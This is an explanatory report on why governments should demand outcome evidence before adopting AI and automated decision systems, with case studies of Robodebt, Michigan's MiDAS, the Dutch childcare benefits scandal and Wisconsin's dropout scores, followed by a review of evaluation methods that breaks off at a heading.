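# Requiring evidence of benefit before governments adopt AI systems

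## What does it mean to require evidence of benefit before a government adopts AI?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI), software that finds patterns in data to predict, classify or write, for a growing share of routine administration. Welfare offices use it to flag suspicious claims, hospitals to rank patients by risk, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and officials to draft and summarise documents. US federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses in 2024, more than double the year before, according to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026). *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign body Open Rights Group, cites over 1,500 public contracts for AI in Britain, with a reported value of £3.35 billion.

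A requirement of evidence of benefit bars a public authority from putting an AI system into use until someone has shown that using it improves results. Much of the public debate about AI in government concerns other issues, such as fairness and privacy. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that this debate often skips the prior question of whether a system works or brings any benefit. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, similarly found that official guidance had plenty on how to manage the risks of AI but little on how to decide whether to use it.

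### Benefit, comparator and safety

*Benefit* means an improvement in an outcome that matters to the public or the service, measured against what would have happened without the system. Fewer wrong payments or fewer deaths from sepsis would count, but staff liking the new software would not be enough on its own.

The second half of that definition is the hard part. Y(1) is a person's outcome if the agency uses the system, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome if it does not. The benefit is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone affected. Nobody observes both values for one person, so an evaluator has to estimate the missing one from a comparison. That estimate is only as credible as the study design.

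The *comparator* is the existing practice or alternative against which an evaluator judges the system. Ho and colleagues want evaluators to use existing practice, including its errors, because an agency that insists on zero bias may reject a tool that is less biased than its own officials. Srinivasan and Laird add options that involve no AI. A tool can perform much better than current practice and still be worse than one of these options. An agency worried about fraud, for example, could write simple rules that flag odd entries, give human reviewers better software, or require two-factor login.

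*Safety* means that a system does no more harm than the authority has decided to accept. A system can be safe or beneficial without being both. A chatbot that nobody consults is safe but useless, while a triage tool that shortens the average wait may endanger a small group of patients whom it ranks too low. Many calls for proof in advance concern safety alone. In a YouGov poll that Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites, 87% of respondents would back a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, but such a law would not require proof that the systems are useful. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would license systems that meet requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A system could arguably meet all five without improving the service.

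### From correct output to better outcome

Telling an official that a person's risk is 80% improves nothing until the official acts differently. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds its framework on this point. A prediction leads to an assessment (a label such as "high risk"), the assessment informs a decision, and the decision affects the outcome, all within a workflow that the organisation changed when it introduced the tool. The system helps when a correct output changes a decision and that change improves the outcome. *Accuracy evidence* shows that outputs are correct, which is only the first of these steps. *Outcome evidence* covers all of them, because it shows that using the system changes results for people or for the service.

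In an invented example, a welfare office receives 100,000 housing-support claims a year and has staff to review 5,000. They choose claims at random and find errors in 10%, or 500. A vendor offers a tool that ranks claims by the probability of an error. The vendor reports that, in its tests, 30% of the 5,000 top-ranked claims contained an error. At that rate, the office's 5,000 top-ranked claims would contain 1,500 errors. The office's aim is for more tenants to receive the right amount.

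The output may be wrong. Accuracy evidence applies to an *intended use*, meaning a specific task, set of users and setting, but the vendor tested its tool on another region's claims under older rules. In this office, 11% of the top 5,000 claims contain errors, barely better than chance. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool that Raji and colleagues discuss, had a similar problem. Its reported score was above 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers checked it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged so many patients without sepsis that staff began to distrust it.

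Even if the ranking is as good as the vendor promised, decisions may not improve. They may stay the same because reviewers who have seen many false alarms go back to choosing cases themselves. They may also get worse if busy reviewers stop payments because of a flag, without reading the file. Governments usually respond to that danger by requiring a human check. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that, according to the great majority of the research, people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect. Requiring a human check is therefore not evidence that the second link, from a good ranking to better decisions, holds.

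The third link can break even when reviewers use the list well and find all 1,500 errors. Claim A has a 60% chance of being wrong by £5 a month, and claim B a 20% chance of being wrong by £200. If a review corrects whatever it finds, reviewing A is worth £3 a month on average and reviewing B is worth £40, yet the tool puts A first. Raji and colleagues describe the general problem. If X is what the agency knows about a person, and 1 and 0 now mean with and without the intervention, standard tools select people whose expected outcome without help, E[Y(0) | X], passes some risk threshold. A tool built to do the most good would select on the expected improvement, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Choosing between them is partly a matter of values, since an agency may want to reach the worst-off first even where others would gain more. An agency that buys a ready-made risk score makes this choice without noticing.

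The third link also includes side effects. If the office starts suspending payments during flagged reviews, which it never did during random ones, 3,500 tenants with correct claims will wait for their rent money. The size of the benefit also depends on what the tool is compared with. The tool finds 1,500 errors, 1,000 more than random selection, but if a one-line rule (review any claim where the rent rose by more than a fifth) would find 1,300, the tool's advantage over that rule is 200.

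An agency that measures only an AI tool's overall effect on outcomes can judge whether to go ahead, but learns little else. Raji and colleagues point out that it can find out what needs fixing by measuring the tool's effect on decisions separately from the effect of those decisions on outcomes. The problem may be how staff use the tool or what the agency does after someone is put on a list.

### Gates, thresholds and timing

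An *adoption gate* is a rule or body that can stop a public authority from using a system until the system meets stated conditions. The *evidentiary threshold* is the kind and strength of evidence needed to pass the gate. The strength of the gate and the level of the threshold vary separately. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a strong gate with a low threshold, at least for evidence of benefit. City departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council can refuse. The reports that departments submit, as Green describes them, set out the technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance.

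The main difference between requiring proof before adoption and auditing a system already in use is that an audited system runs until someone finds fault with it. By then, withdrawing it may also do harm. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of Italy's data protection authority, which blocked the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT in 2023, after many people had come to depend on them. Leaving them in use and banning them both risked harm. An agency that has let go the staff who used to do the work by hand would face a similar problem. Audits do detect problems that no advance proof can, such as performance that worsens as the population changes, and Green's proposal for requiring evidence before adoption includes monitoring afterwards. But an ordinary audit does not measure benefit. Ho and colleagues compare four common methods, and neither benchmark tests, red teaming (in which testers attack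 the system to find its flaws), impact assessments nor audits can establish what effect a system has caused.

Evidence about outcomes comes from using a system, so in practice an evidence requirement restricts general use but allows trials. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the tool. A pilot in one office can provide more evidence, as can results from another authority with a similar caseload. Some evidence requirements also allow *conditional adoption*, which lets an agency use a system for a limited time while it collects the missing evidence.

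Whoever decides whether to adopt a system can make two kinds of error: wrongful admission, which lets in a useless or harmful system, and wrongful refusal, which rejects or delays a good one. In the housing office, if the tool would correct 1,000 more payments a year, waiting two years for trial results leaves 2,000 payments uncorrected. If it is the version that suspends rent money for 3,500 blameless tenants, every year of use without a trial repeats that harm. A higher threshold for evidence reduces wrongful admissions but adds wrongful refusals, and only better or faster evidence reduces both. Harmful systems are easier to notice than wrongful refusals, because tenants whose payments stop will complain, while tenants whom a refused tool would have helped never learn of it. A merely useless system may be the hardest to spot, because it wastes money without harming any tenants.

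### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. If it falls on the people affected, the agency can use the system, and a tenant who thinks it wronged her must prove that it did. The agency cannot use the system without evidence if the burden falls on the agency or the vendor. Under licensing as Malgieri and Pasquale describe it, a product is unlawful until the party that wants to sell or use it proves otherwise. Green proposes that agencies justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. An agency could not use an algorithm without sufficient evidence that it improves human decisions.

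The main argument for placing the burden there is that the people affected by a tool lack the information to judge it. A tenant sees only her own decision, so she cannot tell whether the tool does better or worse than the old practice across thousands of claims. Mackenzie-Gray Scott similarly argues that individual members of the public should not be responsible for recognising and challenging bad systems.

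It is harder to decide whether the agency or the vendor should provide the evidence. Ho and colleagues read US procurement law as putting the burden on vendors, who must keep evidence that what they supply meets the contract's quality requirements. They see this as an advantage because agencies are short of evaluation staff. But the vendor in the housing example could prove a 30% hit rate without knowing whether tenants receive the right rent, which only the office can find out. A contract can also prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose draft licence for an AI platform forbade any "test or review" of it, though the clause was removed in last-minute negotiations. Srinivasan and Laird advise agencies to treat a vendor's refusal to answer questions about evidence as a red flag.

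### Three families of gate

*Health technology assessment* (HTA) is the structured appraisal of a health technology's effects and costs, which helps a health system decide whether to pay for it. A specialist body does the appraisal, which, under the definition the McMaster Health Forum uses, compares the technology's consequences with those of existing alternatives. England's is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It usually assesses products before they go into routine use, although NICE's *For NHS decision makers* also covers products already in the National Health Service (NHS). NICE can refuse a product mostly by withholding a recommendation. For a few high-impact products, a recommendation now brings national funding, much as it does for medicines, and the first topics under that scheme include AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer. Outright refusals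 look rare so far. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues report in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* that 23 of 27 published evaluations recommended early or routine access to at least some of the products, though in 15 they list effectiveness data as an essential gap.

*Procurement rules* leave the decision with the buying agency. The agency's main chance to require evidence is before it signs the contract, with further chances at the pilot, at delivery and at renewal. Ho and colleagues note that US rules let an agency require tests on a first example of a new product before it commits to the full purchase. The agency can refuse to buy, but it is also the organisation that wants the tool, and a system that its own staff build may never go through procurement.

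An *algorithmic impact assessment* (AIA) is a documented review of a system's likely effects, which some governments require before the system is used. The agency normally writes it about its own system. US federal policy requires one for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The document must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, and an agency reviewer independent of the project checks it for gaps, according to Ho and colleagues. An agency can state an expected benefit without having measured one. The assessment can block adoption only if someone who reads it has the power to reject the system.

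### Why governments are a special case

A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can, with some trouble, change banks. The tenant in the example has only one housing office and cannot opt out of its ranking tool, which her taxes help pay for whether or not it works. There is also no competing office whose better results would make the problems at hers visible. A firm that buys useless software loses business to its competitors and eventually notices, but an agency can run a useless system for years without finding out. Markets are a crude test of benefit, but public services mostly lack even that, so governments have to gather the evidence deliberately.

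Requiring evidence of benefit before a government adopts AI has a precedent. US federal agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of economically significant regulations since the 1970s, as Srinivasan and Laird point out, and a faulty ranking tool, like a faulty regulation, repeats the same mistake in every claim it is applied to. One objection is that governments redesign forms and reorganise whole departments without trial evidence, so it is odd to single out AI. This has force for minor tools, such as software that tidies an official's emails, where a trial could easily cost more than the failure it guards against. Green accepts this, and would apply the heavier burden only to uses whose stakes are above a certain threshold.

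## What has happened when governments adopted automated systems without such evidence?

In the 2010s, Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands each automated part of the search for overpaid benefits, and each pursued thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Inquiries and courts have since examined all three. A dropout-prediction system in Wisconsin's schools caused no scandal, and its predictions were fairly good, but after almost a decade researchers could not tell whether it had helped anyone graduate. These cases show how untested systems fail, but not how often, because they came to light only when something went wrong or somebody looked.

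### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare office while on benefits. If the averaged income was higher, the department based a debt on the difference.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops work and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Australia's tax year starts in July, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, and she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that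 averaging assumes steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs and especially for students.

Officials could have known this before launch. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and Whiteford found that it contradicted social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. The scheme began as a pilot, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but a pilot provides evidence of benefit only if someone checks whether the people who receive debt notices owe the money.

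Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running.

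A very cheap accuracy test would have been enough to expose the fault. Staff could have taken a few hundred old cases with fortnightly payslips on file, calculated each debt both ways and compared the answers.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system followed decision trees that the agency had supplied, and a federal district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit brought by several claimants. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It found fraud if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, or if she ticked certain answers, even when she indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The software had no way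 to assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount and, if the claimant did not pay, pursued her tax refunds and wages.

According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court, MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, which created many artificial mismatches. Robodebt had the same flaw but averaged earnings over a longer period.

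The agency had received warnings, although the timing of some is unclear. Its consultants had recommended that the software only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. According to a later U.S. District Court opinion, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". But the consultants were less cautious in other ways. They recommended spreading earnings evenly where better information was missing, and wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

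Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software had made alone and 44% of those that the software had passed to an investigator, MIRS News Service reported. The better-known figure of 93% comes from a first, partial review, which Michigan Public covered in *State review* (2016). A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In one batch, 72% of reversals involved averaged wages, and the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The percentages therefore measure how often the agency lacked grounds for a fraud finding. That is still a terrible record,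 and the 44% suggests that human review was a weak safeguard, since staff who made fraud decisions could use the same decision trees as the software.

The agency could have found this fault before launch without a large trial, by drawing 100 flagged cases at random and having examiners investigate them fully without sending any demands. If the true rate of unsupported findings was 70%, roughly the overall rate in the final review, 19 out of 20 such samples would have shown a rate between about 61% and 79%.

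Refunds came to $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state, and a $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*. The approval came more than eight years after the agency turned the feature off. The supervisors responsible won a separate federal case because the claimants could not show that the procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

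### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Administration pays parents a childcare allowance and reclaims it from those who turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff checked the riskiest ones by hand. Algorithms were central to singling out people as potential fraudsters, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands (Dutch News, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

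A flag from the model did so much damage because of an older repayment rule. The tax office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the childcare costs could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Without needing a risk score, a fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The cabinet resigned the following month. In 2024 the tax office was still not equipped to compensate the victims properly, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't overambitious* (2024).

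A random sample would have exposed the model's part in this. When staff check some randomly chosen applications alongside those with high scores, they learn whether the model finds more errors than chance would, and whether it over-selects people whose applications are no worse than anyone else's. The *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), from the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers random sampling and the risks of such systems in the same chapter. But a random sample of applications would not have exposed the repayment rule, because that required someone to follow the selected families and record what they had done wrong and what they then had to pay.

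### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Each year it used more than 40 facts about every public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

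When early warning systems for schools launched, the best-known evidence for them came from two 2007 studies in Chicago and Philadelphia. These showed that attendance, behaviour and coursework could identify pupils likely to drop out. The US Department of Education did not run a randomised trial of whether acting on such warnings helped until 2014, in 73 schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. By 2015 more than half of US public schools already had an early warning system.

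Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils. The predictions of who would graduate on time were reasonably accurate. About 97% of pupils rated low-risk did so, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and under 70% of those rated high-risk. When one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not were picked at random, the risk scores ranked them correctly 80% of the time.

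To measure benefit, the researchers could not simply compare pupils with different labels, because high-risk pupils were less likely to graduate in the first place. They used the cut-off between labels instead. DEWS labelled a pupil high risk if the estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. A pupil with an estimate of 0.754 was therefore high risk and one with 0.756 was moderate, although the two were practically alike. If the high-risk label brought useful help, graduation rates should jump at that point. In the notation of potential outcomes, where Y is 1 for a pupil who graduates on time and 0 otherwise, and u is the estimate plus the margin, the effect is

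τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785].

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, fitting a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measuring the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Using 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, they estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Being labelled moderate risk rather than low risk added an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval that also included zero.

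This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it does not show that DEWS failed. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But too few pupils were near the cut-off. By a standard calculation, the same design would need about four times as many to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The estimate also compares one label with another rather than DEWS with no DEWS, and it leaves out pupils far below the cut-off, who were the most likely to drop out.

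Good predictions probably achieved so little partly because a label did not lead to any particular action. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils but did not require it, and about a third of districts did not regularly log on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no set guidance on how to respond to a score and did not systematically record what they did. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether the scores were not useful or the help pupils received was ineffective.

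Perdomo and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, that finding the pupils at risk was never the hard part. They built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils this model ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual data. The model with individual data predicted better, but this may not matter for results. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If tutoring raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces about 360 extra graduates from either list.

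That argument assumes that help works equally well for all pupils who are not already almost certain to graduate. If it works best for the pupils in most trouble, the individual scores have some value. Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and finding those schools did not require machine learning.

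The individual scores also worked against one of the state's aims, which was to help disadvantaged groups. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating on time, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach these White pupils before non-White pupils with the same chance of graduating.

Wisconsin could have learned more by introducing DEWS in some districts before others and recording what schools did with the labels. Results on graduation would have taken at least four years. The state could have compared DEWS with a simple list of struggling schools much sooner, using past cohorts whose results it already had.

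### What the Dutch government knows about its AI now

In October 2024, nearly four years after the childcare scandal brought down the cabinet, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* reported that 70 government organisations had used or were using 433 AI systems. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use. The auditors concluded that the government did not know whether many of its systems worked as intended. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, although Dutch impact assessments are meant to prompt them to do so. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms that the government set up after the scandal.

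The organisations reported these answers themselves, and the auditors did not test the systems. A system whose performance is unknown may be working well, and a minor one may not need much study. But the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, so the label "minor" warrants some suspicion. The Court does not seem to have repeated the survey. In April 2026, the newest item on its *ICT and open data* page was a January 2025 report on cloud services.

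### What a benefit test would not have prevented

In the three benefits scandals, much of the harm came from law and policy. Robodebt's algorithm did simple arithmetic correctly, but the policy behind it treated an average as proof of a debt. MiDAS applied the agency's own rule that failing to respond meant fraud. A more accurate system would not have made that lawful, because the US Department of Labor held that fraud findings required a full investigation and could not come from an automated system. The Dutch model was itself faulty in its use of nationality, but a model that identified every parent with incomplete paperwork and nobody else might have ruined more families, because the repayment rule would have applied to all of those parents. Legal review has to catch faults like these, and outcome evidence can help only if it includes what happens to the people a system flags correctly.

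An agency could also pass its own test by choosing a convenient measure of benefit. MIRS News Service reported that Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, so MiDAS was very successful if judged by revenue alone. Its director later testified that, apart from occasional minor problems, "it did what we thought it was to do".

Evidence also has no effect if the people who receive it can ignore it. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A test result before launch might also have been ignored unless it reached someone who had the power to stop the scheme and no stake in the savings. Governments can stop such systems, as Amsterdam did when it tested a welfare fraud model in a pilot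 and dropped it.

A rule that required evidence of benefit only for AI might not have applied to Robodebt and MiDAS, the two simplest systems. Robodebt averaged incomes and MiDAS followed decision trees, so a department that wanted to avoid scrutiny could plausibly have argued that neither was AI. A rule for any automated system used to accuse people or take their money would have covered both.

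## Which kinds of study can show that an AI system helps?

An agency that has to prove a benefit can choose among six kinds of study. To get accuracy evidence, it can look up the system's benchmark score, test the system on past cases, or run it alongside staff who never see the output. To get outcome evidence, it can put the system into use and compare results before and after, introduce it in some offices earlier than others, or test it in a randomised trial. Studies later in this list generally take longer and cost more, but they come closer to measuring what would have happened without the system.

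The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, gives detailed advice on studying systems in use. It supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's handbook on evaluating policy. Under this guidance, evaluators should first look for a way to run an experiment and use other methods where an experiment is not feasible or appropriate.

### Benchmarks and past cases

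A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers. A benchmark score costs little to obtain and can rule out a product that fails at the basic task, but it doesn't measure how the product performs on an agency's own cases or with its own staff. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial in which the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors who could not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it already scored far higher than the doctors, so a better model would not necessarily have helped them more.

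A test on past cases can use the agency's own files. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 old examinations from five NHS screening services. They used 39 months of follow-up to see which women turned out to have cancer. The software had picked out 54% of these women, and the first human reader had picked out 44%. A test like this is quick, puts nobody at risk, and can be large enough to check how a system performs for small groups.

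The choice of cases can make the results misleading. Researchers often add positive cases to save effort. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 9% of the examinations came from women with cancer, compared with about 1% in the NHS files. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI beat radiologists on image sets that researchers had assembled for the comparison. AI only matched radiologists when it was compared with their original readings of consecutive women at screening.

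Records of past cases also lack some of the correct answers. A benefits office, for example, knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigated it, so a tool can score well by copying the investigators' habits. Even so, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists at least four eye-imaging products whose best published evidence was a test on past cases.

### Why most flags from an accurate fraud tool are wrong

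Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent. A vendor offers a tool with 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of fraudulent claims, and 95% specificity, meaning it does not flag 95% of honest ones. The tool flags 900 fraudulent claims. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 4,950. Of the 5,850 flagged claims, only about 15% are fraudulent.

The tool classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, which sounds impressive until one notices that software that never flagged anything would score 99%. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, the share of flags that are right is

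sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

If the vendor tests the same tool on a file in which half the claims are fraudulent, 95% of its flags will be right. An agency therefore needs to know how common fraud is among its own claims to interpret a vendor's figures. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1% for even half its flags to be right.

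Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. The tool is very useful for choosing which claims to investigate, because investigators who picked claims at random would find fraud in 1% of them. But if the agency stops payments to everyone flagged, it cuts off 4,950 honest people.

### Silent running

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases where the agency plans to use it, but its output does not affect any decision. This tests the data feeds and computer systems, and it tests the AI system on current cases, which may differ from those in the old files.

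Kelly and colleagues ran their software silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect decisions about patients. In the test on past cases, it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further examination, slightly more than the first reader's 5.5%. In the first weeks of silent running, it would have recalled 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, when the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The software still ranked women by risk as well as before, so its main accuracy score did not reveal the problem. The threshold for recall was wrong because the researchers had set it using images from 2016. After they reset it, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the human readers' rates. If the software had been making real decisions, it could have sent hundreds of healthy women for needless tests.

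A silent trial cannot show how staff would respond to an AI system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that hid the AI's output from radiologists. This removed any risk that they would trust it too much during the evaluation, but left unknown whether they would do so in normal use. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on guidelines for silent trials, would like such trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. This would be a sensible minimum because it catches expensive mistakes at little cost, but a tool could pass and still be of no benefit.

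### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to study a system in use is to compare results from before and after it was introduced. But other things that change over the same period can also affect the results. Agencies tend to buy tools after an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably have been better even without the tool.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead about harm as well as benefit. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors looking for precancerous growths in the bowel found them in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI. After AI became routine, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without it. The doctors may have lost skill, or the patients may have been different. If the doctors did lose skill, an agency that adopts AI first and evaluates it later cannot treat its staff's unaided work as a fair picture of the old practice.

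The Magenta Book guidance gives an invented example in which a department replaces the chatbot on its website with one that uses a language model. User satisfaction rises and calls to the help centre fall, but the department had overhauled the website two months earlier. The evaluators use *contribution analysis*, one of several theory-based methods. They write down how the chatbot is supposed to produce each result, gather evidence on every step and on rival explanations, and judge how credible the whole account is. Satisfaction improved more after the new chatbot arrived than after the overhaul, so they conclude that the chatbot contributed.

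Theory-based methods can help explain why a system worked and for whom. *Realist evaluation* tests claims about which mechanism works in which context. *Outcome harvesting* starts from changes that people have noticed and traces them back to their causes, which helps when nobody could predict the effects. But these methods are not designed to measure the size of a benefit precisely, and an agency needs at least a rough estimate to weigh against the cost. Their results are also more easily influenced by wishful thinking. In the chatbot example, some of the evidence comes from interviews with the team that runs the website. Showing the new chatbot to a random half of visitors would have given a clearer answer.

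### Staggered roll-outs

Introducing a system in some offices first gives evaluators a comparison group for the same months. Suppose that wrong decisions fall from 10% to 7% in the offices that get the tool early, and from 10% to 9% in those still waiting. A before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the full three points. A *difference-in-differences* estimate subtracts the change in the waiting offices:

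(10 − 7) − (10 − 9) = 2 percentage points.

This is right only if both sets of offices would have improved equally without the tool, which is doubtful when the keenest offices volunteer to go first. In another of the guidance's invented cases, 300 general practices sign up for a pilot of a tool that monitors patients with chronic lung disease. Practices with sicker patients may have been more likely to join, so the evaluators match patients in the pilot with similar patients elsewhere before comparing trends. Matching can account for age or severity of disease, which are in the records, but probably not for a doctor's enthusiasm. The evaluators start work a year after the tool's national rollout, but a randomised trial would have been feasible if planned from the start.

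An agency that is staggering its roll-out anyway can draw lots to decide which sites go first, so that the early sites aren't just those that volunteered. This adds almost no cost. Sánchez mentions a trial of this type in four stroke centres. With only four sites, a change of management at one could distort the result, so more sites are better.

### Randomised trials

Drawing lots makes two groups alike on average, in ways that evaluators can measure and in ways they cannot. If enough cases are involved, a later difference in results is due to the system. Software suits this approach because an agency can control exactly who has access to it. The Magenta Book guidance lists three things to randomise:

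- **Access.** Some officials get the tool and others do not. The agency can also randomise by case, so that one official sees the tool's output for some applications but not for others. This works in a small office, but switching back and forth may confuse people.
- **Timing.** Everyone gets the tool eventually, and chance decides who gets it first.
- **Encouragement.** Everyone can use the tool, but a random group also receives training or reminders. This suits a tool that is already available to all.

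A study that encourages only some officials to use a tool needs an extra step in its analysis. Suppose that 70% of the encouraged officials use the tool and 8.8% of their group's decisions are wrong, while 30% of the other officials use it and 9.6% of their group's decisions are wrong. Encouragement raised use by 40 percentage points and cut the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. Among officials who used the tool because they were encouraged, the tool therefore cut the error rate by 0.8 / 0.4, or two percentage points. If the encouragement included training that also made officials more careful in general, this figure overstates the tool's effect.

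A randomised trial can still mislead if it uses a bad measure of success, as the guidance's own fraud example shows. One group of officials has an AI fraud flag and another does not, and each group assesses about 20,000 invented grant applications. The group with the flag rejects 10% and the other rejects 5%. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, so twice as many people are known to have been wrongly rejected with the tool as without it. If that share is 4%, for instance, appeals overturn 80 of the 2,000 rejections made with the tool and 40 of the 1,000 made without it. Yet the guidance treats the equal shares as a sign that the tool did not lead to more rejections of legitimate applicants. A footnote in the guidance acknowledges that some wrongly rejected applicants will not appeal. It also suggests a better measure, which is to have people outside both groups recheck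 the decisions.

### How many cases a trial needs

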